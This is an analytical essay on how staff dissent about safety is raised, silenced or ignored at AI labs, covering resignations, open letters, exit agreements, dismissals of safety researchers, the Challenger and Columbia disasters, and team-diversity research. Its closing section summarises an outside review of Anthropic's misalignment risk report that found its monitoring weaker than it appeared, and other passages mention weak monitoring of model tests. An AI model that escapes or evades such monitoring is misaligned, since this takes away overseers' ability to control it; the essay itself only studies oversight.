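Public dissent at the labs goes back at least to 2020. Around the end of that year, a group of senior staff left OpenAI, and seven former employees founded Anthropic in 2021. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026), they left because they thought OpenAI's leaders were putting commercial growth ahead of safety. Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, said more mildly in the Lex Fridman interview that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own.

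These departures fit the leverage hypothesis in one respect, since few dissatisfied employees can raise enough money to start a rival. But Anthropic's founders included some of OpenAI's most senior researchers, and even they apparently couldn't change the company enough to want to stay. Once they left, they could no longer object in OpenAI's meetings. Their departure is a clear case of attrition making staff more alike, probably at both companies, because Anthropic started with people who already agreed about what was wrong with OpenAI.

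Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru, also in December 2020, concerned different harms. Gebru co-led an AI ethics team and had co-written a paper about large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. It covered their energy use, the biases they pick up from training data, and the risk that people mistake fluent text for understanding. Managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google ended the employment at once. The company described this as accepting a resignation, while Gebru called it a firing.

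About 2,700 Google employees, roughly 2% of the staff of its parent company, Alphabet, signed a letter of protest. Google reviewed the episode and changed how it handles sensitive departures, but Gebru didn't return. In February 2021, it also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying she had broken its rules on confidential files. So Gebru's expertise, seniority and support from colleagues weren't enough to win a dispute over criticism of technology Google was building.

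### When nearly everyone signed

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the dismissal as a board member. Altman returned in under a week, and most of the board left.

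This episode shows the staff's leverage more clearly than any other, but they used it against the board, which had a formal duty to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits. The board explained very little and never gave a specific safety reason, so it would be unfair to call the letter a vote against safety. Many employees probably signed just because they thought the company was about to collapse.

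The letter is also weak evidence of what each person thought. Over 90% of a highly selected staff signed it within a few days, when colleagues could see who had signed and a planned sale of employees' shares was at risk. We can't tell from the number of signatures how many people agreed and how many only went along.

### What 1,171 signatures mean

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The version with 1,171 signatories asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means using AI to build better AI, and the signatories fear it could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results.

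On the evening of the launch, Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures so far with the number of staff listed on LinkedIn. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) reprinted the figures.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

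LinkedIn gives only a rough count of employees. Anthropic reported only 5,300 employees at the end of September, so unless it shrank over the summer, at least 10.3% of its staff had signed. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI's total later rose to 394. That is about 3.8% of its LinkedIn count.

Even if only a small share of all staff signed, a large share of researchers may have. For example, if a quarter of Anthropic's 5,300 employees did research and four in five of its signatories were researchers, about a third of its researchers would have signed. These proportions are invented, but a lab could easily work out the real ones. Employees who didn't sign didn't necessarily disagree, since some may not have seen the statement in time or may avoid signing anything.

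A bigger problem with counting the signatures as dissent is that employees who signed were mostly agreeing with their bosses. The signatories include Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

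Many signatories still withheld their names. On launch day, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list, showed 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones, so nearly a quarter hid their identity on a statement that their own leaders supported. Some may have wanted to avoid online abuse or visa trouble. Others may have doubted that the endorsement would protect them if the company's position changed.

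A tougher statement from October 2025 got far fewer signatures. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. By November, six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind had signed, but none of the three companies' leaders had, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025).

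The jump from 15 signatures to more than 1,000 doesn't show how much the leaders' endorsement mattered, because the labs had also grown, the Hugging Face intrusion had just happened, and the request was much milder. *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't ask any lab to slow down now. Still, the difference between the two counts is a good reason not to treat support for a future option to slow down as support for stopping.

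### A resignation that colleagues endorsed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on the labs, but didn't dismiss it as fake. Coxon also complained that researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

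Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), publicly replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10% and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Several other colleagues endorsed Coxon's concerns. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

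It's remarkable that a senior employee could say this publicly about their employer, and it suggests Anthropic's staff can voice at least one very serious worry. But many of them joined because of that worry, and their chief executive largely shares it. An argument inside the company against training the next model would be a harder test of the culture. Coxon's endorsers agreed about the danger and kept working there, so the resignation doesn't show how the company would respond to such an argument.

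Coxon's account also limits what outsiders can infer. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that racing would eventually force it to cut corners. "Whistleblower" therefore seems wrong, since he didn't reveal a hidden flaw or a suppressed warning. He did describe what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pressing ahead. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months.

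Leaving cost Coxon money, which makes his objection more credible. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

By November, the worries were more about particular decisions. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two labs. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed to delays in pretraining a recent model and argued that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

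Two dozen people would be about 0.15% of the two companies' LinkedIn headcount, and some of the sources may not work at either company. "Many employees" could mean 50 or 2,000. A reporter writing about fear will hear more from frightened people than from contented ones. The article is good evidence that the argument is happening, but not of how many people are on each side.

### The industry's pace or the employer's decision?

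Staff can object that the whole industry is moving too fast, or that their own employer is about to do something unsafe. The second objection is more useful for judging a lab, because the lab can act on it alone and has something to lose.

| Episode | Main target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders, 2020–2021 | Their employer's priorities | They left |
| Gebru, 2020 | Google's response to a critical paper | Gebru lost the job |
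| Letter backing Altman, 2023 | The board's dismissal of Altman | Staff won within days |
| Emails to OpenAI's executives, 2026 | Weak monitoring of tests | Executives kept to the schedule |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The industry's pace | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |
| Coxon, September 2026 | The race, including both employers' part in it | Coxon left and Amodei largely agreed |
| Mills's sources, November 2026 | Plans to release or train models | The companies cited delays and new requirements |

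In these cases, staff who challenged their employer over safety mostly lost or left. The big win for staff was the 2023 letter, which wasn't a safety objection. The labs were much more welcoming when staff criticized the industry's pace. That criticism may well be right, but it's also comfortable for an employer because it makes governments and all the labs together responsible for acting.

Seven famous episodes can't establish a rule, and they leave out objections that managers quietly accepted. Some evidence suggests that ordinary dissent was easier than the table implies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, wrote that until then they could raise concerns and disagree openly. They had little reason to flatter the company, although praising its old culture also helped their case that it had changed.

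An assessor should therefore ask the lab for objections that would have taken time or money to accept, including those it rejected. If managers can name only objections to what other companies or governments are doing, the lab's openness hasn't been tested much.

### Do scarce researchers get their way?

Curi offers the most direct evidence for the leverage hypothesis. The most sought-after researchers have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and they can criticize company strategy on social media in ways most employees of large companies can't. One OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers.

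Researchers may have won several changes. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers openly criticized the group. Staff also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company has since backed an Illinois transparency bill and, very late, a California bill on independent audits. Anthropic's researchers complicated its attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

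People who take credit for a change may exaggerate their part in it. A source close to the Trump administration who said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI seems more persuasive, because the remark was a complaint. But frustrated negotiators also look for someone to blame. OpenAI says that internal debate is healthy, but that its policies follow from what it sees in its own technology. Other sources told Curi that executives were adapting to safety incidents and a political backlash.

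These explanations are hard to separate because staff, the public and the incidents were all pushing OpenAI in the same direction. A better test would be a case where staff and powerful outsiders wanted different things. The Pentagon dispute comes closest, since the government was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. But the company's leaders publicly defended those limits, so it's unclear how much difference the researchers made.

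The changes that Curi credits to researchers all concern politics, regulation or government contracts, and none is a delayed model or a repeated safety test. Researchers may also win delays and repeat tests without the public knowing. But executives refused when two employees asked for better monitoring of OpenAI's tests, a request much closer to everyday safety work. Those two may not have been stars, so their failure doesn't refute the hypothesis. It does suggest that an assessor should ask whether an ordinary tester can stop a release, as well as whether a famous scientist can embarrass the company.

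The hypothesis also predicted that objections would come disproportionately from the strongest staff. The prominent names on *Pacing the Frontier* fit this prediction, though reporters notice a chief scientist more readily than a junior tester. Staff have leverage because they are hard to replace, so equally scarce people hired from more varied fields could have just as much.

### The harms that few people raise

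The biggest staff protests of 2026 were about AI escaping human control or improving too fast for anyone to manage. Bias, pollution from data centres, lost jobs and harm to vulnerable users have all drawn public criticism, but none has produced a staff letter on the scale of *Pacing the Frontier*. The GPT-4o update, which reached ordinary users directly, didn't produce one either.

Staff have sometimes organised around other harms. In February 2026, more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). That was less than a fifth of the number who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

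Shared beliefs could explain the gap. If a lab attracts people who worry about extinction, their objections will tend to be about extinction. But someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of everyone dying has good reason to prioritize it. Staff may also handle bias or harm to users through routine reviews that never become news, and the press may prefer stories about extinction.

Gebru's case weakly supports the idea that hiring affects which harms a lab's staff raise. Google had hired people to study the ethics of AI, and they raised harms that the teams building language models were not emphasising. It's only one case, and studying such harms was their job. Even so, a lab can have loud, sincere and senior dissenters who all worry about the same thing.

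An assessor can check for this by collecting the problems that users, regulators and outside researchers have reported over the past two years and sorting them by type of harm. For each type, the lab should be able to say whether any employee raised it before outsiders did. If outsiders keep finding a kind of harm that no employee mentioned, the lab probably has a gap in detection, even if its staff argue freely about superintelligence.

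## Separate the effect of hiring from pay, secrecy and fear of dismissal

If a lab's staff are alike and seldom object, its hiring may be the reason. But they may also be quiet because they signed a confidentiality agreement, are waiting for shares worth millions of dollars to vest, or heard that security escorted a colleague out of the building. Hiring more varied staff would do little about these other causes, because new recruits would get the same contracts and shares.

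### The agreements OpenAI gave to leavers

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox broke the story. In a report that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Piper wrote that even admitting the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the promise could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

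Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's second report, which found that two departing employees had seven days to decide whether to sign and that most people signed. After one man refused and sought a lawyer, OpenAI stopped saying it could cancel his equity and instead said it could prevent him from selling it. At a private company that is nearly as strong a threat, since staff can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale.

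Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Leaked documents containing such provisions had his signature on them, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. He may have signed them without reading them, but Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, later accused him in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). Whether or not Altman knew, the threat to take back equity worked even though OpenAI never carried it out.

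People signed the agreements when they left, so the agreements are a good explanation for silence among former staff but a poor one for silence in meetings. They could still have contributed to silence in meetings indirectly, because worried employees who don't hear why colleagues left may each think they are the only one.

OpenAI dropped the clauses that May and released most former employees from them. If the contracts had been holding people back, criticism should have followed, and it did. On 4 June, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". VentureBeat printed the full text, which asks labs for four things:

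- no agreements that ban criticism over risks, and no retaliation through people's equity
- an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- a culture in which staff can raise concerns openly, provided they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

The timing is only suggestive. Two of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers had just resigned, so the press was already paying attention. At least one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had chosen to give up his vested equity to speak freely, so the release can't explain his signature.

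Six of the eight former employees signed by name, but only one of the five current employees did, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The other four, all then at OpenAI, signed anonymously. Exit agreements can't explain their anonymity, since they hadn't left. Fear of losing their jobs is the obvious alternative. But this is a sample of only 13 people, all of whom volunteered.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for giving few details of what the company had done wrong. That is fair, but people keeping a specific secret and people with only a general worry might well write the same vague letter.

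### What an objection can cost

Business Insider reports that equity often makes up most of a tech employee's pay. It also quotes an employment lawyer who called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual". Losing unvested equity is more ordinary and doesn't depend on a threat. Employees who leave before their shares vest usually forfeit them, whether they resign or the company dismisses them.

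Suppose a tester has $4 million in unvested shares and thinks that trying to block a release raises the chance of losing the job by 5 percentage points. The expected cost of objecting is $200,000. If the tester thinks the objection has a 10% chance of working, stopping the release must be worth at least $2 million to them to justify objecting. These numbers are invented, and few people would do the calculation, but the result would be the same for a virologist and a machine-learning engineer who held the same shares and estimated the same odds.

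A star with standing job offers has less money at risk, because a rival may replace the lost shares. So this pressure should silence ordinary staff more than the people the leverage hypothesis describes.

Shares create a second pressure, because everyone who holds them may lose money if a release slips. An anonymous channel for raising concerns would protect a tester's job but not the value of the shares.

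The clearest case of financial pressure is the 2023 letter backing Altman, which employees signed while a planned share sale was at risk, though many had other reasons to sign. Kokotajlo's choice and Coxon's resignation two months before vesting show that conviction can outweigh money for some people. They don't show how often it does, because employees who stay quiet and keep their shares don't make the news.

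### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. A week later the three published a four-page letter, and each posted an account of what the company had told them. The table combines details from *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026).

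| Employee | Work | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni | Helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied a leak | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR's investigation of the intrusion | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody gave him details or put anything in writing |
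| Wang | Program manager on the safety team | She accessed an executive's email | She had received access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it |

Balesni concluded that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the three also denied leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that each had broken them more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI doesn't dismiss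 people for raising concerns, and that it strongly agreed with the trio's recommendations, which included continued work with outside evaluators.

OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information was involved or when the alleged mishandling took place. It may have legal or privacy reasons, but nobody outside the company can check the charge without those details. The three have an interest in how their conduct looks, and may not know everything the investigators found. Both accounts could describe the same events, since a researcher might regard a conversation with METR as part of the job while a manager regards it as a breach. Wang has explained why she still had access to the inbox, but the published accounts don't establish whether she used it improperly. Deciding who is right would require the policies, the messages and the access logs.

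Most of their colleagues presumably haven't seen those either, so the dismissals could discourage dissent even if OpenAI was entirely justified. An employee who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that speaking up cost the three their jobs may keep quiet. The three wrote that current staff had become afraid to speak, though no published survey has tested this. Insiders were still describing their worries to Mills in November, but this is weak evidence against fear because people who don't trust internal channels may be more likely to talk to a reporter.

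OpenAI has had earlier disputes of this kind. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and that part of the real reason for his dismissal was a memo he had sent to the board about weak security. OpenAI denied this. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* describes a safety executive who lost her job after opposing AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

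A run of such cases would make staff nervous whether or not each one was retaliation. It doesn't establish retaliation, because safety researchers who work with outsiders have more chances than most staff to break rules about confidential information. Testing for retaliation would also require knowing how OpenAI treated people who broke the same rules but had never objected to anything. A lab could give an assessor a list of those cases with the names removed.

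### When the worried people leave

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligence. Both resigned in May 2024. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that their team then disbanded, though OpenAI said it was redistributing the work across the company. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products".

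*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety remained by August. He didn't think those who left had coordinated, and described "people sort of individually giving up". Kokotajlo was a critic of OpenAI, and his August figure was second-hand because he had left in April. He also said that some of the remaining staff were doing similar work on other teams, and that OpenAI had other people working on the safety of its current models.

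If the estimate is right, 30 people were about 4% of the roughly 770 employees OpenAI had in late 2023. A random group of six employees would have had about a 21% chance of including at least one of them. With 16 such people and the same headcount, the chance falls to 12%, and OpenAI's growth would have lowered it further. Labs don't pick release committees at random, but they make many decisions in ordinary meetings, and those became less likely to include anyone whose job was AGI safety.

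Such meetings may also become more pleasant. Fortune (2024) reported that Mira Murati often had to settle arguments between safety-minded researchers and the commercial team. Once enough people on one side have left, there are fewer arguments, which an observer could mistake for agreement.

Departures like these are the attrition in Schneider's model. An assessor who measured how alike staff were only after people had left would wrongly attribute the similarity to hiring. OpenAI's hiring was also changing at the time, which makes the effects of hiring and departures harder to separate. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that new staff often came from product, sales and marketing, while earlier staff had come from AI research or safety communities. The company's staff were probably becoming more varied by profession while the share focused on AGI safety shrank.

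Kokotajlo thought people at the labs agreed because the majority and people's incentives both shape which views count as reasonable. He had also noticed a "chilling effect" on publishing research about AGI risk. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 and gave limits on publishing as one of his reasons. So secrecy can itself lead people who would have objected to leave.

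Some of this dissent only moved. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both went to Anthropic, where they may have strengthened safety work.

### Challenger and Columbia

NASA's two shuttle disasters show that warnings can fail even when stock options and exit agreements play no part. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. Six months before the launch, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had written to his managers that a seal failure could kill people.

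The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to fly below 53°F (12°C). NASA officials challenged them. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers approved the launch. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, concluded that they had reversed Thiokol's position "to accommodate a major customer". The NASA officials who made the final decision did not know that the engineers had objected.

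Thiokol's engineers had similar training and worked for the same company, but they noticed the danger and said so. In discussing temperature, however, both sides looked only at past flights with damaged O-rings, some of which had launched in warm weather. The commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Nobody on the call had made that comparison. Its absence weakened the engineers' case, which managers then overruled.

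In 2003, a piece of foam struck Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return 16 days later, killing another seven people. While it was in orbit, engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing, but managers didn't pursue the requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that, although somebody normally has to prove the shuttle is safe, the engineers had to prove it was unsafe. They couldn't do that without the pictures. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it.

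In the Columbia case, some people did not voice their concerns, and managers did not act on the concerns they heard. An assessor who read only the emails people sent would have underestimated how much went unsaid. The comparison with AI labs has limits, because NASA's engineers knew roughly what foam or a bad seal could do to a shuttle, while people at a lab may disagree about whether a model is dangerous at all. But the burden of proof matters in both settings. If a lab releases a model unless someone proves it unsafe, a tester who strongly suspects a danger but has no time for another test will be unable to stop the release.

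### What each cause predicts

The causes leave different traces, so the record can sometimes show which was at work.

| Cause | What it predicts | Where the known cases fit |
|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spots | Misses outside the staff's common training, and no private worry | No clear case at a lab. Challenger's missing comparison fits in part |
| Secrecy | Former staff speak once the company releases them, and teams lack facts that others hold | OpenAI's exit agreements |
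| Money | Silence rises with unvested shares and eases after they vest | Possibly the 2023 letter backing Altman |
| Fear | Worry appears in anonymous surveys and after people leave, but not in signed comments | The anonymous names on "Right to Warn", and possibly OpenAI after October 2026 |
| Loss of safety staff | Objections about one kind of risk fall when particular people leave | Possibly OpenAI in 2024 |
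| Failed uptake | Written objections predate the release | Challenger, the emails to OpenAI's executives and, if testers recorded their unease, the GPT-4o update |

The effects of pay and fear of dismissal are hard to separate, because both lead staff to keep their worries private. The best evidence would come from staff who face only one of these pressures. A new employee with few shares can still fear dismissal. Someone whose shares have all vested may fear it less, but still has a stake in the share price.

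A lack of private worry among staff is also ambiguous, because the release may be safe. It is evidence of a blind spot only if a serious flaw turns up later.

Cases of failed uptake and secrecy are the best documented, and cases of shared blind spots are the least well documented. Shared blind spots may still be common, because the record doesn't include flaws that nobody has found yet.

### A study that could separate them

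To isolate the effect of similarity among reviewers, a lab would have to vary it while keeping contracts, pay and managers the same. It could randomly assign its qualified reviewers to teams with either similar or mixed training. Every team would review old test reports in which outsiders had planted flaws. Before meeting, each reviewer would send private notes to an independent researcher. The team would then discuss the report, and a manager who didn't know about the flaws would decide what to fix.

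Suppose each kind of team reviews 100 planted flaws, and a flaw counts as noticed if at least one member sees it. The similar teams notice 60 flaws and raise 48, and managers act on 36. The mixed teams notice 75 and raise 60, and managers act on 45. Both kinds of team raise 80% of what they notice, and managers act on 75% of what each raises, so the whole difference comes from noticing flaws. If the similar teams had also noticed 75 but raised only 48, the problem would be in speaking up. The study would need about 150 flaws for each kind of team to have an 80% chance of finding a difference as large as 60% against 75%, and more if a few unusually good or bad teams dominated the results.

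The lab could test the effect of fear of dismissal by letting a random half of its teams submit objections anonymously. To test the effect of pay, it could use vesting dates, which it usually sets when it hires someone, so they have little to do with the quality of a particular model. If the same people object more in the three months after a large block of their shares vests than in the three months before, pay is a likely reason.

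No lab should dismiss people at random to see who goes quiet. But a regular anonymous survey could measure the effect of dismissals that happen anyway. Imagine that 70% of OpenAI's staff had said in September 2026 that they would object to an unsafe release. If that fell to 50% by November among teams that worked with outside evaluators, and to 65% elsewhere, the extra 15-point drop would suggest that the October dismissals had frightened the people most like those who left. (OpenAI hasn't published such a survey, and these figures are invented.)

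The independent researcher would ask new hires how dangerous they think AI is, ask again each year, and interview everyone who leaves. This would show whether staff were already like-minded when hired or became so as people who disagreed quit. The lab would also have to provide reviewers' training and work history, vesting schedules, records of who could see which test results, and a dated log of objections and decisions. The researcher would need to keep the private notes and survey answers from managers, because frightened staff would otherwise give answers that couldn't get them into trouble.

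Nobody loses a job or a share sale over an old test report, so an exercise with planted flaws will understate the effects of fear and money, however large the sample. The researcher would also need records from real releases. Ideally these would include objections that people wrote but never sent, as Rocha's did, but a lab that searched its employees' drafts would give them another reason to keep quiet. Asking people after the release what they had decided not to say would be less accurate but probably wiser.

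## Choose between different hires, outside reviewers and protected channels

A lab whose staff miss safety problems, or keep quiet about them, can hire people with different training, let outsiders review its work, or give staff a protected way to object. Different hires mainly help with detection. Outside reviewers can also help with voice, because the lab's managers don't decide their promotions. A protected channel makes speaking up safer, and it can improve uptake if somebody has to answer each objection, but it can't reveal a flaw that nobody has noticed.

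The three options also have different drawbacks. Good candidates are expensive and take months to find. Outside review takes up staff time and requires the lab to share secrets. A protected channel costs little to set up, but a lab that takes objections seriously will sometimes have to delay a release.

### Do diverse teams perform better?

More diverse teams perform better on average, but the difference is too small for anyone to notice. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) combined 2,638 correlations from 615 reports in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*. They registered their methods before they had results, which left them less room to choose an analysis for the result it gave.

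| Type of diversity | Correlations | Average | Range expected to hold 80% of true correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 1,105 | 0.014 | −0.18 to 0.21 |
| Cognitive | 747 | 0.020 | −0.17 to 0.21 |
| Job-related | 786 | 0.042 | −0.15 to 0.23 |
| All | 2,638 | 0.024 | −0.17 to 0.22 |

Even the highest average, 0.042, is tiny. If diversity and performance both follow a bell curve, a team with above-median job-related diversity has about a 51% chance of above-median performance. But results vary a lot between settings, and that chance would be about 45% at the low end of the job-related range and 57% at the high end.

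The "cognitive" label can mislead, because most of the results under it concern level of education or type of degree. The evidence on personality and intelligence was inconclusive. Adding a security engineer to a team of machine-learning researchers increases its diversity of degree and function, but neither kind of diversity had a substantial link with performance.

Wallrich and colleagues also looked for moderators, which are conditions that strengthen or weaken the link. They classed a task as highly complex if it required postgraduate education or extensive expertise, which would include testing AI models. Cognitive and job-related diversity were more positively linked with performance on complex tasks, but demographic diversity was not. When they considered all their planned moderators together, complexity mattered only marginally, and only for cognitive diversity. The average correlation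 was 0.058 for research and development teams and 0.020 for other teams, both very small.

They had also planned to test psychological safety, which is whether people feel they can speak up without being punished, but too few studies reported it. This gap matters for anyone staffing a lab, because a virologist who is afraid to contradict the head of research will improve few decisions.

### Rare errors barely move an average

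A meta-analysis of team performance can't show how often a team catches serious flaws. Nearly half of the studies it covered concerned management teams, and some measured team performance by the company's financial results. A safety team may do routine work for most of the year but be extremely important on a single day.

Suppose a team reviews 100 test reports a year, two of which contain a serious flaw. A uniform team misses half of these flaws and a mixed team misses a quarter. If neither team makes any other mistakes, the uniform team gets 99% of its reviews right and the mixed team 99.5%. Across individual reviews, the correlation between a team being mixed and its review being right is about 0.03, which is about as small as the correlations in the meta-analysis, even though the mixed team misses half as many flaws. If the mixed team also took 10% longer, its manager might reasonably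 rate it the worse team.

The comparison is loose, because Wallrich and colleagues correlated the results of whole teams, not single decisions. It also doesn't show that mixed teams catch more flaws. But a lab shouldn't dismiss the idea just because the average correlation is low, and it shouldn't promise its managers that work will generally be faster or better.

### Two experiments closer to catching errors

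In *Is the Pain Worth the Gain?* (2009), Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale asked members of American fraternities and sororities to solve a murder mystery. Each student first studied the clues alone. Three from the same house then began discussing the case, and after five minutes a fourth student joined them, from either their own house or another. Groups joined by an outsider named the right suspect 60% of the time, compared with 29% for groups joined by an insider.

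The improvement seems to have come from the original members, who took more care to explain and reconcile their views when one of them agreed with the outsider against their friends. The outsiders brought no extra clues. Yet groups with an outsider thought they had worked together less effectively and felt less confident in their answer. A lab that judges its review teams by asking whether their meetings go smoothly could therefore break up its best teams.

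In *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles*, Sheen Levine and colleagues (2014) set up small experimental markets in Texas and Singapore. Participants had some training in business or finance and could calculate what each share was worth. They saw the other traders in a waiting room, then traded by computer without talking. In some markets all the traders shared an ethnicity, while others included at least one trader from an ethnic minority. Prices in the mixed markets fitted the true values 58% better. In the single-ethnicity markets, traders' errors were more correlated and crashes were worse.

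Levine and colleagues suggest that people put too much trust in the decisions of others who resemble them. If someone like you pays far too much for something, you may assume they know something you don't. A tester who doubts a biology score but sees that five similar colleagues are unworried may make the same assumption about them.

Both experiments are more relevant to safety review than a study of company profits, because their tasks had right answers and a tempting way to get them wrong. But the participants were novices who barely knew one another's work, and neither result has a well-known direct replication. In other market experiments, bubbles mostly disappear once the same traders have repeated the exercise a few times. The benefit of having a stranger in the group may also fade after a year of working together. Wallrich and colleagues also found no significant average link between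 ethnic diversity and team performance, which gives a lab little reason to expect gains this large.

The experiments varied social identity, not expertise. A US lab can't use them to justify selecting candidates by ethnicity, which federal law forbids. It can recruit from more places, and it can invite someone from another part of the company to a review. Inviting a colleague takes so little effort that a lab could try it on alternate reviews and compare the results.

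### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

Outside reviewers don't have to fit in with the team. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right.

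The reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and gave less credit than Anthropic did to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also suggested that its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

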